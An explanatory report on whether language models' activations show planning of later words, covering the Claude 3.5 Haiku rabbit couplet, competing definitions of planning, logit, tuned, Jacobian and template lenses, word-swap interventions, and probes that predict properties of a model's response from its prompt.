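# Words a language model might say later: whether its activations show planning, and what post-training changes in them

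## Next-token prediction and what would count as planning

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network takes in the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This procedure has no separate place for an outline or a draft. But in computing the probabilities, the network produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have learned to read words from these activations that the model has not written yet and in some cases never writes.

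Much of the argument about words a model might say later concerns one couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active in the model at the line break, before it had written any of the second line.

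"Rabbit" may have been present in the activations because carrots are associated with rabbits, because it was a likely word a few places on, or because the network was using it to choose the words that would lead up to it. It makes much sense to speak of planning only in the last case. A related question is what changes in the activations, including those on the user's own words, when a raw text predictor is trained to be a chat assistant.

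### From text to a probability

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, and a lookup table gives each token a vector, which has about four thousand numbers in a model with eight billion parameters. The network, a transformer, keeps one such vector at every token position and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running sum is called the residual stream, and "activation" will mean its value at one layer and one position.

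A layer does two kinds of work. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a mask limits it to the current position and earlier ones, so the vector at "carrot" can never depend on "grab". A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, as *Thinking into the Future* (2026) sets out, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores $z$ into probabilities:

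$$p(v)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{v'}e^{z_{v'}}}$$

A lens is a fixed map, such as the unembedding matrix, that converts a vector from a middle layer into a ranked list of words.

The model uses the vector at the line break after "grab it" to predict the next token, "His". Every later position can also read that vector through attention, so any information it holds about "rabbit" could help the model five or six tokens later, though that information might never be used.

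### What the training optimises

Pretraining adjusts the network so that it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a huge body of text. For a text $x_1,\dots,x_T$ the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i \log p_\theta(x_{i+1}\mid x_{\le i}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. During this training the network always conditions on the true preceding text, a practice that *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes under its usual name of teacher forcing. In use it conditions on tokens of its own, which the sampling program either draws at random from the distribution or takes from the top of it.

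The pretraining loss includes every position in the text, regardless of who wrote it. In a conversation transcript, the question counts as much as the answer, and in a novel, every character's lines count equally. A base model, which has only been pretrained, therefore predicts every speaker's text, and none of those speakers represents the model.

Post-training gives it one. By way of example answers and then reinforcement learning, developers train the model to write the turns of a single character, the Assistant. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, write the usual reinforcement objective as

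$$\max_p\; \mathbb{E}\,[R(X,Y)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid X),\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid X)\big).$$

Here $X$ is a prompt, $Y$ a complete response, $R$ a reward for the response, and the KL term a penalty for diverging from a reference model. The optimal solution multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by $e^{R}$, up to a normalising constant. Unlike in pretraining, the reward applies to the response as a whole, and the model only conditions on the user's words, so no term in the objective rewards predicting what the user will type.

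### Why the next word can depend on a later one

After "His hunger was", English allows hundreds of words. Which of them are good choices in this poem depends on whether a rhyme for "grab it" lies within reach afterwards. Probability theory makes the dependence exact. If $s$ is the text so far, the probability of "like" is the total probability of all the ways to finish that begin with "like":

$$p(\text{like}\mid s)=\sum_{c}p(\text{like},c\mid s)$$

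Suppose, with invented numbers, that the line beginning "His hunger was" has only three possible endings: "like a starving rabbit" with probability 0.6, "a powerful habit" with 0.3 and "a raging fire" with 0.1. The next word is then "like" with probability 0.6 or "a" with 0.4. If the first line ended in "desire" instead, the three endings might have probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The next word after "His hunger was" would then be "like" with probability 0.1 or "a" with 0.9, only because the probabilities of the endings changed.

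Blondel and colleagues put the same fact into the scores behind the probabilities. The right score for a token $y_t$ in context $s_t$ is

$$q(s_t,y_t)=r(s_t,y_t)+V_q(s_t\oplus y_t),$$

where $r$ is the token's own contribution and $V_q$, the look-ahead term, is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the scores of all tokens that could follow it. Those scores contain look-ahead terms in their turn, and so on to the end of the text. The paper proves that the correspondence runs both ways without loss: a scoring rule for whole sequences converts into exactly one rule for next tokens. Writing one token at a time does not, then, condemn a model to short-sightedness.

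Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, conclude from this result that training on next tokens is in effect training to plan whole sequences, but this does not follow from the mathematics. The proof treats the scores as if a table could hold one for every context. It covers which scores are correct, but not how a network computes them. A network could give "like" the correct probability because second lines of this form are common after first lines of that form, without representing "rabbit" anywhere in its computation.

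Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, call the alternative to planning "improvisation". An improvising model produces the line token by token and settles on a rhyming word only when it reaches the last position. Both strategies can produce the carrot couplet, word for word, so a good rhyme is poor evidence for either, and telling them apart means looking inside the network.

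### Five claims and the evidence for each

People who report that a model "plans" the word "rabbit" may mean any of the following, from weakest to strongest.

1. One can decode "rabbit" from the activation at the line break.
2. One can decode it better from that activation than from the text up to that point.
3. The representation of "rabbit" at the line break causes the model to write "rabbit" later.
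4. The representation also shapes the words in between, such as "like a starving".
5. The activation holds several candidates, say "rabbit" and "habit", and the network chooses one.

Decodability takes the least work to establish. Researchers train a probe, a small predictor that takes the activation as input, or apply a lens, then check whether it predicts the later word more often than chance on new text. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) show in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that this is weak evidence of planning. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that always outputs the same token, or of one that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but neither task requires a plan. Probes can also recover information that a network never uses.

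The network computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain information that the text lacks, and an ideal reader of the first line would predict the later word at least as well as any probe. But activations can make the later word easier to predict. Testing the second claim therefore requires a matched baseline, which is a predictor of similar power, trained on the same examples, that sees only the words. An even better baseline uses a different language model's activations on the same text, which separates what this model will write from what any competent reader would expect.

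An experiment by Yan and colleagues supports the claim that later tokens can be decoded from a model's activations, but it did not test whether the activations predict those tokens better than the text already written does. They had two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, write 60 random guesses of adult heights in a row, and fitted regressions from the activations to later guesses. The fit fell steeply with distance. At a fixed distance of eight tokens, it improved as the list grew, until the activations explained nearly 0.8 of the variance in Llama's guesses and close to all of it in Qwen's. They chose random guessing because each guess should be independent of the one before, but the models always picked the most likely token, so the starting number determined the entire list. They did not fit a matching regression on the numbers already written.

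Testing whether a representation causes the line's ending requires changing the representation. Lindsey and colleagues did this in two ways at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" representation, the line ended much more often in other rhymes, such as "habit". When they added the representation of "green", the line could end in "green" instead of a rhyme. Such experiments need a control that pushes the activations equally far in a random direction, because any strong enough disturbance may spoil a rhyme. For the same reason, making the line end in a word chosen in advance is stronger evidence than only removing the original word.

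A representation can cause a later word without affecting the words in between. Hanna and Ameisen give the example "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent "Austin" at the position of "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". The word "is" would come next anyway, since one can predict it without knowing any capitals. The fourth claim therefore needs an intervention that changes the intermediate words in a way that makes the target more likely. One check is to take the second line out of its poem, delete its last word and let the model fill the gap. If the model completes "His hunger was like a starving" with "rabbit" more often than it does lines written for other rhymes, the intermediate words made "rabbit" more likely.

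A model that represents both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break may not be choosing between them. An ordinary next-token distribution also ranks many words, and rhymes for "grab it" could be active through association alone. Each candidate must have its own effect on the line. A result from Haiku comes close to meeting this standard. When "rabbit" was suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", a line whose middle fits the new ending. To show a choice, one would also have to vary the relative strength of the two candidates at the line break and find that this determines which line the model writes, including the words before the rhyme.

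### Two definitions of planning

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model forms a representation at an earlier position that encodes properties of one or more later goal tokens. In backward planning, it uses this representation to generate the tokens that come before the goal. "Backward" refers to reasoning back from the goal, though the model still generates text in order. Planning is implicit if the representations are in the activations and explicit if the model writes them out. It is successful if the representation helps cause the model to produce the goal tokens and if the intermediate tokens make the goal more likely.

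Hanna and Ameisen define forward and backward planning more strictly. They require that the representation cause a specific token or concept to appear beyond the next position in forward planning, and that it cause a context which "licenses" that token in backward planning. Maar and colleagues require only that the representation exist, and use causation as the test of success. This report uses their wider definition from here on.

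Nainani and colleagues work with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. Each direction belongs to a "latent", which ideally stands for one concept. Let $t$ be the position under test, $y_n$ the token that the model is about to produce and $y_m$ a future token, with $t<n<m$. A latent is a *future-token encoding* for $y_m$ if its direction, multiplied by the unembedding matrix, has $y_m$ among its top $K$ tokens. It has *precursor influence* if subtracting a multiple of its direction at position $t$ and generating the text afresh has three effects:

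- $y_n$ changes;
- at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$ changes;
- $y_m$ disappears from the output.

Under this definition, a model plans when a single latent meets both conditions. If the latent affects $y_m$ only at the position just before it, the team classes the case as improvisation. The team withholds judgement if $y_m$ already appears in the prompt or if the intervention turns the output into nonsense.

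Haiku's couplet shows precursor influence if $y_n$ is "like". Without "rabbit", "a" replaces "like", "powerful" replaces the next word, and "rabbit" no longer appears. The couplet would not show precursor influence if $y_n$ were "His", because both versions begin with that word. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, ended its second line with "a crunchy habit", and Nainani and colleagues found nothing there that met both conditions.

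The two definitions treat the choice of an article differently. Maar and colleagues asked questions with answers such as "an eye" and shifted the activation near the end of the question toward "heart". The models then wrote "an" less often and "a" more often, before any noun had appeared. This meets their definition of backward planning, because a representation of the answer changed the word leading up to it. It does not meet the condition of precursor influence if the noun is a single token, because the article is $y_n$, the noun is $y_m$, and there is no token between them to change. Nainani and colleagues claim in an appendix that their criteria work at any distance of one token or more, but the condition as written cannot be met at a distance of one.

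Such cases arguably should be left out, because a network might treat "an eye" as one long word, with "an" as its first piece and no planning involved. Hanna and Ameisen, who also count articles as planning, consider this objection and answer it with sentences like "there is 1 dog left", where the verb has to agree with a number that comes after it. "Is 1 dog" is unlikely to be a single unit. Their answer seems right, but it only supports planning one or two words ahead, which is much easier than arranging a line of verse.

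In another respect, the pair of conditions from Nainani and colleagues is more lenient. Precursor influence requires that the intermediate words change, but not that the original words made $y_m$ more likely. An intervention that changes the line's subject would pass as long as the result still reads as sensible text, but the success criterion of Maar and colleagues would exclude it. The difference matters in practice. When Hanna and Ameisen pushed Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme, the larger ones changed both the rhyme and the words before it, but the new words did not make the new rhyme easier to reach.

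## How future words are read from activations

A transformer's unembedding matrix is made to translate only the last layer's activations into words. To read "rabbit" from an activation in a middle layer, a lens has to replace the layers above it with something else, and the lenses differ mainly in what they use as the replacement.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Because the residual stream is a running sum, the final vector at position $t$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ plus everything that the later layers add:

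$$h_{\text{final},t}=h_{\ell,t}+\sum_{j>\ell}u_{j,t}$$

The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist described in 2020, leaves out the sum. It treats the activation as if it were already the final vector and applies the model's own last steps:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and "norm" is the rescaling that the model always performs just before it.

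The logit lens needs no fitting, and it works well near the output, where the remaining layers add little. It often fails in earlier layers, because layers also change the coordinates in which they represent things. The direction that stands for "rabbit" in a middle layer may not be the one that $W_U$ converts into a high score for "rabbit". *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) lists the known failures: the readouts are biased towards certain tokens regardless of the input, they are unreliable in early layers, and the method does not work at all on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

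*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives an example from Gemma-3-4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers examined, the logit lens returned possible next words such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

One can try to learn the missing correction from data. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits a matrix $A_\ell$ and a bias vector $b_\ell$ for each layer and decodes $A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell$ instead of $h_\ell$. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) describes the training: the map starts as the identity, and an optimiser adjusts it to minimise

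$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,p_{\text{lens}}),$$

the divergence between the model's final next-token probabilities and those of the lens. The tuned lens thus learns to guess, from a middle layer, what the model will predict at the end.

Training a lens on the model's final prediction makes it poorly suited to showing the intermediate steps. Suppose a question leads the model from "Mars" to "red". An activation that represents "Mars" is a good clue that the answer will be "red", so training favors returning "red" even before the model has computed it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) observed this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. On a prompt of this kind, the tuned lens's top token was "red" from 38% of the network's depth onwards, and "Mars" reached only lower ranks. They also found that in the early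 layers the matrix $A_\ell$ did almost nothing, and the whole advantage over the logit lens came from the bias $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

The same objection is stronger for planned words. At the end of "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the next token is a line break or the first word of the new line, so a lens trained to reproduce that token is not trained to return "rabbit". Future Lens (Pal et al., 2023) instead predicts tokens at later positions. But any map fitted to predict what comes later will pick up whatever tends to follow an activation, whether or not the activation helps cause it.

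### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues built their lens from effects instead of predictions. If one changes the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ very slightly, the final vectors at $t$ and at every later position $t'$ change too. For small enough changes the relationship is linear, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the average of these matrices over prompts and over all pairs of positions with $t'\ge t$:

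$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\text{prompts},\;t'\ge t}\Big[\,\partial h_{\text{final},t'}\,\big/\,\partial h_{\ell,t}\,\Big]$$

To read an activation, one multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's own last steps, as before:

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix $I$, this is the logit lens. Differentiating the sum at the start of this section shows what the logit lens misses. For the same position,

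$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}=I+\sum_{j>\ell}\frac{\partial u_{j,t}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}},$$

so the Jacobian is the identity plus the response of the later layers. For a later position $t'>t$ the identity drops out, since the residual stream does not run from one position to another. The only route is through attention in the layers above $\ell$.

The computation for all layers goes as follows.

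1. Run the model on a sequence of 128 tokens and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Choose one coordinate $i$ of the final vector and add up its values over all positions. Backpropagation, the standard method of computing derivatives in a neural network, gives the derivative of this sum with respect to every stored activation.
3. For each layer, average these derivatives over the positions of the activations. This gives row $i$ of that layer's matrix.
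4. Repeat for every coordinate, then average the matrices over a thousand sequences of text that resembles pretraining data.

The sum in step 2 runs over all positions, but the attention mask prevents an activation from affecting earlier positions, so only pairs with $t'\ge t$ contribute. Step 2 also uses a sum where the formula has an average. When all sequences have the same length, this multiplies the matrix by a constant, which the normalisation removes.

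Fitting the J-lens takes a lot of compute. A model whose vectors have 4,096 coordinates needs 4,096 backward passes per sequence, though each pass serves all layers and a computer can run many in a batch. After fitting, a readout takes one matrix multiplication per layer. The lens can also be fitted on fewer sequences. In tests by Gurnee and colleagues, it beat the logit and tuned lenses with as few as ten, and according to the notes to Anthropic's published code, *jacobian-lens*, about a hundred sequences give a usable lens.

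Small differences in how lenses are computed matter when comparing them. For Sonnet 4.5, the team took derivatives of the second-to-last layer, because including the last block sometimes made the readouts noisier. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a set of lenses for another model, includes a warning that using the vector that enters a block instead of the one that leaves it gives a lens so close to the correct one (a cosine similarity of 0.96) that the error can be mistaken for noise.

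On the Gemma prompt about webs, the J-lens returned "Spiders" starting at layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 to layer 24, before the logit lens showed any word for spider. At layer 25, the J-lens readout changed to "legs" and "claws".

### A lens with two words

A toy example shows what the averaging does. The vocabulary is "the" and "rabbit", each activation has two coordinates, and $W_U$ is the identity. We omit the normalisation and the softmax, and use the activation $h=(3,1)$.

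The logit lens reads off the coordinates, which gives "the" a score of 3 and "rabbit" a score of 1. Now suppose that the average effect on the output at the same position is

$$J_{\text{now}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0\\0&0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{now}}h=(1.2,\;0.2),$$

and the average effect on later outputs is

$$J_{\text{later}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{later}}h=(0,\;6.8).$$

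The activation favours "the" as the next word and "rabbit" as a later one. Of the 6.8 points for "rabbit", 6 come from the first coordinate, which the logit lens decodes as "the". In this imaginary model, the same signal raises the scores of both words, as might happen in a network that has already selected a noun but has to produce the article first.

The standard lens uses the mean of the two matrices:

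$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0\\1&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad Jh=(0.6,\;3.5)$$

"Rabbit" scores 3.5 and "the" scores 0.6, although "the" is more likely to be the next word. The scores don't show when either word is due. They would be the same if the activation favoured "rabbit" immediately and had no effect later, or if "rabbit" were due in two tokens or in fifty. A J-lens readout therefore mixes words to say now with words to say later.

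Nearly all the pairs of positions in the mixture link a position to a later one. A sequence of 128 tokens contains 8,256 pairs with $t'\ge t$, and in only 128 of them, under 2%, are the positions the same. But when Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, a small share of pairs carried most of the total. Many of these linked a position to itself or to its near neighbours, especially in the later layers. The others involved a few positions that affected many later ones or were affected by many earlier ones. Most of the later effects in a J-lens may therefore be on the next few tokens, with some long-range effects from a handful of positions.

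### What the construction guarantees

By construction, adding a small vector $\delta$ to an activation changes the final vectors by $J_\ell\delta$, to first order and on average over the corpus. This gives the J-lens a causal basis that a probe lacks.

To read an activation, the readout multiplies $J_\ell$ by the whole of $h_\ell$, which treats the activation as one large change from zero. Because the network is not linear, the derivation does not guarantee that $J_\ell h_\ell$ resembles a vector the network would produce. Empirically, the resulting lists still often name sensible concepts.

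Averaging also makes the Jacobian less exact for any single input. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) computes a modified Jacobian for one input, with the nonlinear parts of the network held constant, and reproduces the model's output almost exactly. Gurnee and colleagues gave up that exactness deliberately. They argue that the Jacobian of one prompt mixes the model's general readiness to use a word with the specific role the word's representation plays in that prompt, and that averaging keeps the readiness. So "rabbit" at the top of the list means that the activation contains something that, across ordinary text, makes "rabbit" more likely now or later, but the later layers may not use it in this poem. Of the five claims about "rabbit", the readout alone supports only the weakest, that the word can be decoded, and each of the others needs its own experiment.

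Is the contrast between causal and correlational lenses as sharp as it sounds? Yan, Ding and colleagues give a reason for doubt. Let $f(h)$ be the average of the present and later final vectors, considered as a function of the activation. If activations follow a Gaussian distribution, a result known as Stein's lemma implies

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)]=\mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the slope of an ordinary least-squares regression of $f(h)$ on $h$. Under this assumption, the average causal effect and the best linear predictor are the same matrix.

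*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Neel Nanda wrote at Anthropic's request, explains the advantage of Jacobians in a way that seems to conflict with this. Nanda argues that a regression finds everything the model tends to compute once it represents "basketball", including associations. An infinitesimal nudge is too small to trigger that further processing, so the Jacobian captures only what is already there. This is right about a single Jacobian, but an average of many also reflects how the slope varies between activations, and for Gaussian activations that average agrees with the regression.

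The difference must come from where the assumptions fail. Activations are not Gaussian. More importantly, the final vectors depend on both the activation and all the other positions in the text, whose contents are correlated with the activation. A regression on the activation therefore includes effects that come from those other positions, while a derivative holds them fixed. Unlike the other lens, the tuned lens also targets only the next token and has a bias term. These differences seem enough to explain why the two lenses behave so differently, but no one in this exchange has measured how much each contributes.

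### Directions for words, and the swap

Every J-lens score belongs to a direction in the residual stream. In many models the final normalisation is $N(z)=\Gamma z/r(z)$, where $r(z)$ is the root-mean-square size of $z$ and $\Gamma$ a diagonal matrix of learned weights. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses this to write the score of a word $w$, whose row in $W_U$ is $u_w$, as

$$\frac{\langle d_\ell(w),h_\ell\rangle}{r(J_\ell h_\ell)},\qquad d_\ell(w)=J_\ell^{\top}\Gamma^{\top}u_w.$$

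The denominator is the same for all words, so the ranking depends only on the activation's dot product with each $d_\ell(w)$. Gurnee and colleagues leave out $\Gamma$ and call the rows of $W_UJ_\ell$, one for each token, the J-lens vectors.

There are more tokens than coordinates, so any activation can be built from J-lens vectors in many ways, and a full decomposition is uninformative. The team instead defines the J-space as the set of activations that are weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. A search algorithm finds the point in this set nearest to a given activation. In the middle layers, the J-space part never explained more than 10% of the variance of activations beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

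The vectors also make it possible to exchange one word for another. Let $v_s$ be the vector of the word to remove and $v_t$ that of the word to put in. Form the matrix $V=[v_s\;v_t]$ and compute the two strengths

$$c=V^{\dagger}h,$$

where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The swap exchanges the entries of $c$, an operation written $\sigma$, and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

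$$h_{\text{patched}}=h+V(\sigma(c)-c)$$

The pseudoinverse is necessary because word vectors overlap. For example, if "Soccer" has the vector $(1,0,0)$ and "Rugby" has $(0.6,0.8,0)$, the activation $(3.6,0.8,7)$ is 3 parts "Soccer" plus 1 part "Rugby", with 7 left over in a direction that neither uses. Swapping the two strengths gives 1 part "Soccer" and 3 parts "Rugby", so the activation becomes $(2.8,2.4,7)$. The activation's inner products with the two word vectors are 3.6 and 2.8, and using these as the strengths would count the overlap twice.

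Gurnee and colleagues tested the swap by asking Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. At the colon before the answer, "Soccer" was strong in the J-lens, and the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" at all positions, it answered "Rugby". They repeated this over fourteen categories, including languages, countries and animals, always choosing a replacement outside the model's ten most likely answers. The replacement entered the top five in 88% of trials.

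This result is close to what one would expect, since the team built the vectors from effects on output. The result of a second version of the experiment was less predictable. The team made each concept's vector without the lens, by taking the activation after "Tell me about" the concept and subtracting the average for a hundred other concepts. They split each vector into its J-space part, which carried 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder, then scaled both to the same size. Swaps along the J-space part put the replacement in the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swaps along the remainder. The 5% effect disappeared when they also held the relevant J-lens strengths at their original values. So very little of what the model encodes about a sport seems to control which sport it names. All of these answers came right after the colon, so the task tests words due immediately. The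 team's swap of a planned rhyme is the corresponding test for a word due later.

### Comparing the three lenses

To compare lenses quantitatively, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts: two-step factual questions, associations, translation, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming couplets and misspelled words. In each prompt, the model has to work out a known word that is neither in the text nor its next output. They chose one position per prompt and checked whether the word was among a lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer. They combined the results for different values of $k$ into a score, which is 1 for a lens that always ranks the word first.

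The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on factual questions and associations, and substantially on the other four sets, including couplets. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing from couplets and associations, where the next token was only a line break or a full stop.

This test disadvantages the tuned lens by design, because a lens trained to show the next output will miss words that were chosen because they are not the next output. The interventions compare the lenses more fairly. On the two-step questions, the team removed an activation's component along each lens's vector for the hidden word. Removing the J-lens component changed the model's output probabilities about twice as much as removing the others, though this may partly reflect how the team built the vectors. Swaps are a stricter test, because the answer has to change to a particular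 alternative. In all three sizes of Claude that the team tested, swaps along J-lens vectors produced that change substantially more often than swaps along the other lenses' vectors.

The order reverses when the lenses are compared on agreement with the model's next token. The tuned lens agreed most at every depth, and the J-lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. The J-lens paper accepts this as a feature, since the method was not designed to anticipate the output. In its experiments, the directions that best anticipated the output were not the ones that revealed or drove the computation.

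That defence works for hidden steps such as "Mars", but it is incomplete for words due later. Predicting the next token poorly does not mean that a lens predicts later tokens well, and this comparison did not score the lenses on the tokens that actually followed. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* did score them this way, on two small, old models, and found the J-lens worse than the logit lens up to five tokens ahead.

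### Separating now from later

If the standard readout mixes present and later effects, fitting two lenses could separate them. A present-only lens averages the Jacobians with $t'=t$, like the first matrix in the toy case, and a later-only lens averages those with $t'>t$. Gurnee and colleagues tried both on Sonnet 4.5, along with a variant that holds the attention patterns fixed while computing derivatives and another that uses medians instead of means. They report that the choice made little difference overall, though fixing the attention patterns could make the interventions more effective.

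Nanda interprets the same results differently. He says the present-only lenses were only slightly better than the logit lens at recovering hidden words, and that most of the J-lens's advantage came from including later tokens. He adds that, in the team's experience, even the present-only lens was more useful than the logit lens in earlier layers. The score does not measure this well because it counts a word found at any layer, and hidden words often remain readable in late layers, where the logit lens works.

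Yan, Ding and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B with the same six kinds of task. They counted how many consecutive layers, going back from the output, had the true next token as their top token. They also counted the combinations of layer and position at which the hidden word was in the top ten. In addition, they fitted a lens using only the 20% of position pairs with the largest effects.

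| Pairs of positions used | Layers showing the next token | Readouts with the hidden word, all tasks | Couplets only | Two-step questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (standard J-lens) | 0.94 | 18.71 | 19.54 | 16.58 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.07 | 18.84 | 13.28 |
| Later positions only | 0.63 | 15.02 | 16.91 | 16.75 |
| Largest 20% of effects | 1.00 | 22.14 | 21.13 | 16.35 |

They had expected the later-only lens to drop the next token and keep the hidden concepts. It got worse at reading both, and it matched the standard lens only on the two-step questions. Discarding the weakest 80% of pairs helped more than either separation, which suggests that much of the average is noise.

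The couplets matter most for the question of planning. A lens with no information about later effects still found the hidden word in 18.84 places, compared with 19.54 for the standard lens. So the direction that makes Qwen write the word immediately must be close to the one that makes it write the word some tokens later. If so, finding a rhyme word with the J-lens does not show that the model has marked it for later use. However, the differences are small and come from one model and lenses fitted on 200 examples, and the team describes the work as unfinished. Nanda's reading of the Claude results also gives the later tokens a much larger role. It is still unclear which interpretation holds more generally.

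### Where the readouts fail

J-lens readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues call the layers from about 38% to 92% of Sonnet 4.5's depth the "workspace layers", because the top tokens in these layers tend to be abstract and to persist from one position to the next. In later layers, the readout turns into the next token.

The noise lower down could mean that early layers hold no words to read, or that the lens cannot read them. Yan, Ding and colleagues support the second explanation. In Qwen3-8B, they calculated how much the average Jacobian differs from the true mapping because of the network's curvature and non-Gaussian activations. The error was largest in the early layers. But an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that the model also changes at that depth. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries'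 input vectors and varied the proportions. Without using the lens, they measured where each activation lay between the two pure cases. In early layers, its position changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of the depth, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold. Both explanations may be partly true, and neither rules out that a future word is present in earlier layers in a form that the J-lens misses.

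Even within the workspace layers, some readouts make no sense to the people who built the lens. They do not know whether the cause is noise in the averaging, concepts without a one-token name, or their own failure to recognise the content, and they have not measured how often this happens. Nanda expects such errors to matter more for interventions than for reading. Removing an imprecise vector removes only part of the concept, and pushing harder to compensate also pushes the activations further along the vector's incorrect component.

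The clearest limit of the J-lens is that it can show only single tokens. It has vectors only for entries in the vocabulary, so "blackmail" can appear only as "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. A rhyme word in a poem may well be two or three tokens long.

Gurnee and colleagues propose a "template lens" for such words. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. They ran the model on these passages and averaged the activations at the last position. With $\mu_w$ as this average for word $w$, $\mu$ the mean over all words, $\Sigma$ the covariance and $\lambda$ a small constant that keeps the inverse stable, the word's direction is

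$$t_w=(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w-\mu).$$

This is the standard linear rule for distinguishing contexts where the model is about to write $w$ from those where it is not. Stein's lemma again links it to an average derivative, under the same unrealistic assumptions.

On 126 questions with a hidden word of one to four tokens, the J-lens did well on single-token words and much worse on longer ones, while the template lens performed about the same at every length. Swaps showed the same pattern across word lengths. The model answered "Russian" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, and "German" after the Tchaikovsky template was replaced with the Beethoven template.

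The template lens has some of the tuned lens's faults because it also learns from what accompanies a word. It sometimes jumps to the final answer in early layers, and a few words appear at the top of many readouts for no apparent reason. Someone must also choose its word list beforehand. The team's "oracle lens" avoids this by generating phrases, but it is more resource-intensive. Every passage used to build a template stops right before its word, so the template captures what an activation looks like when the word is due next. Using it to detect planned words assumes that the same direction represents a rhyme that is still six tokens away.

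## Decoding later words and properties of the response

To find out what a model's activations hold about text beyond the next word, researchers can have the model write many responses, save the activations from before each response, and train a probe to recover something about the response from them. Future Lens did this for single tokens a few places ahead, and later studies have tried it for whole responses and paragraphs. Because these studies only read activations without changing them, they can help test the first two of the five claims about "rabbit" but not the causal ones.

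### Predicting a response from its prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked at the activation at the end of a prompt, from which a model computes the first token of its answer. They asked whether it also carries properties of the answer as a whole. They used four open models with seven or eight billion parameters (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B), each in a base and a chat version. The models always wrote the most likely token. The team then recorded one of six properties, depending on the task:

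- the length of the answer in tokens;
- the number of steps in the solution to a maths problem;
- the animal in a sentence that continues a children's story;
- the option chosen in a multiple-choice question, after a short explanation;
- whether the answer to a harder multiple-choice question was correct;
- whether the model's verdict on a factual statement matched the truth.

They call the fifth property "answer confidence", but the label records whether the model was right, not how sure it was.

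The team tried to keep the first token from revealing the property. Their example of the problem is a model that answers yes-or-no questions in English or French. The activation shows which language the first token will be in, so a probe could tell a final "oui" from a final "yes" without detecting anything about the model's decision. The team therefore asked for an explanation before the answer in the multiple-choice prompts, and discarded stories in which the animal came in the first two words. One prompt began "Once upon a time, there was a big car named Dependable", and in the model's continuation Dependable cruised down the highway before "a chatty parrot" appeared.

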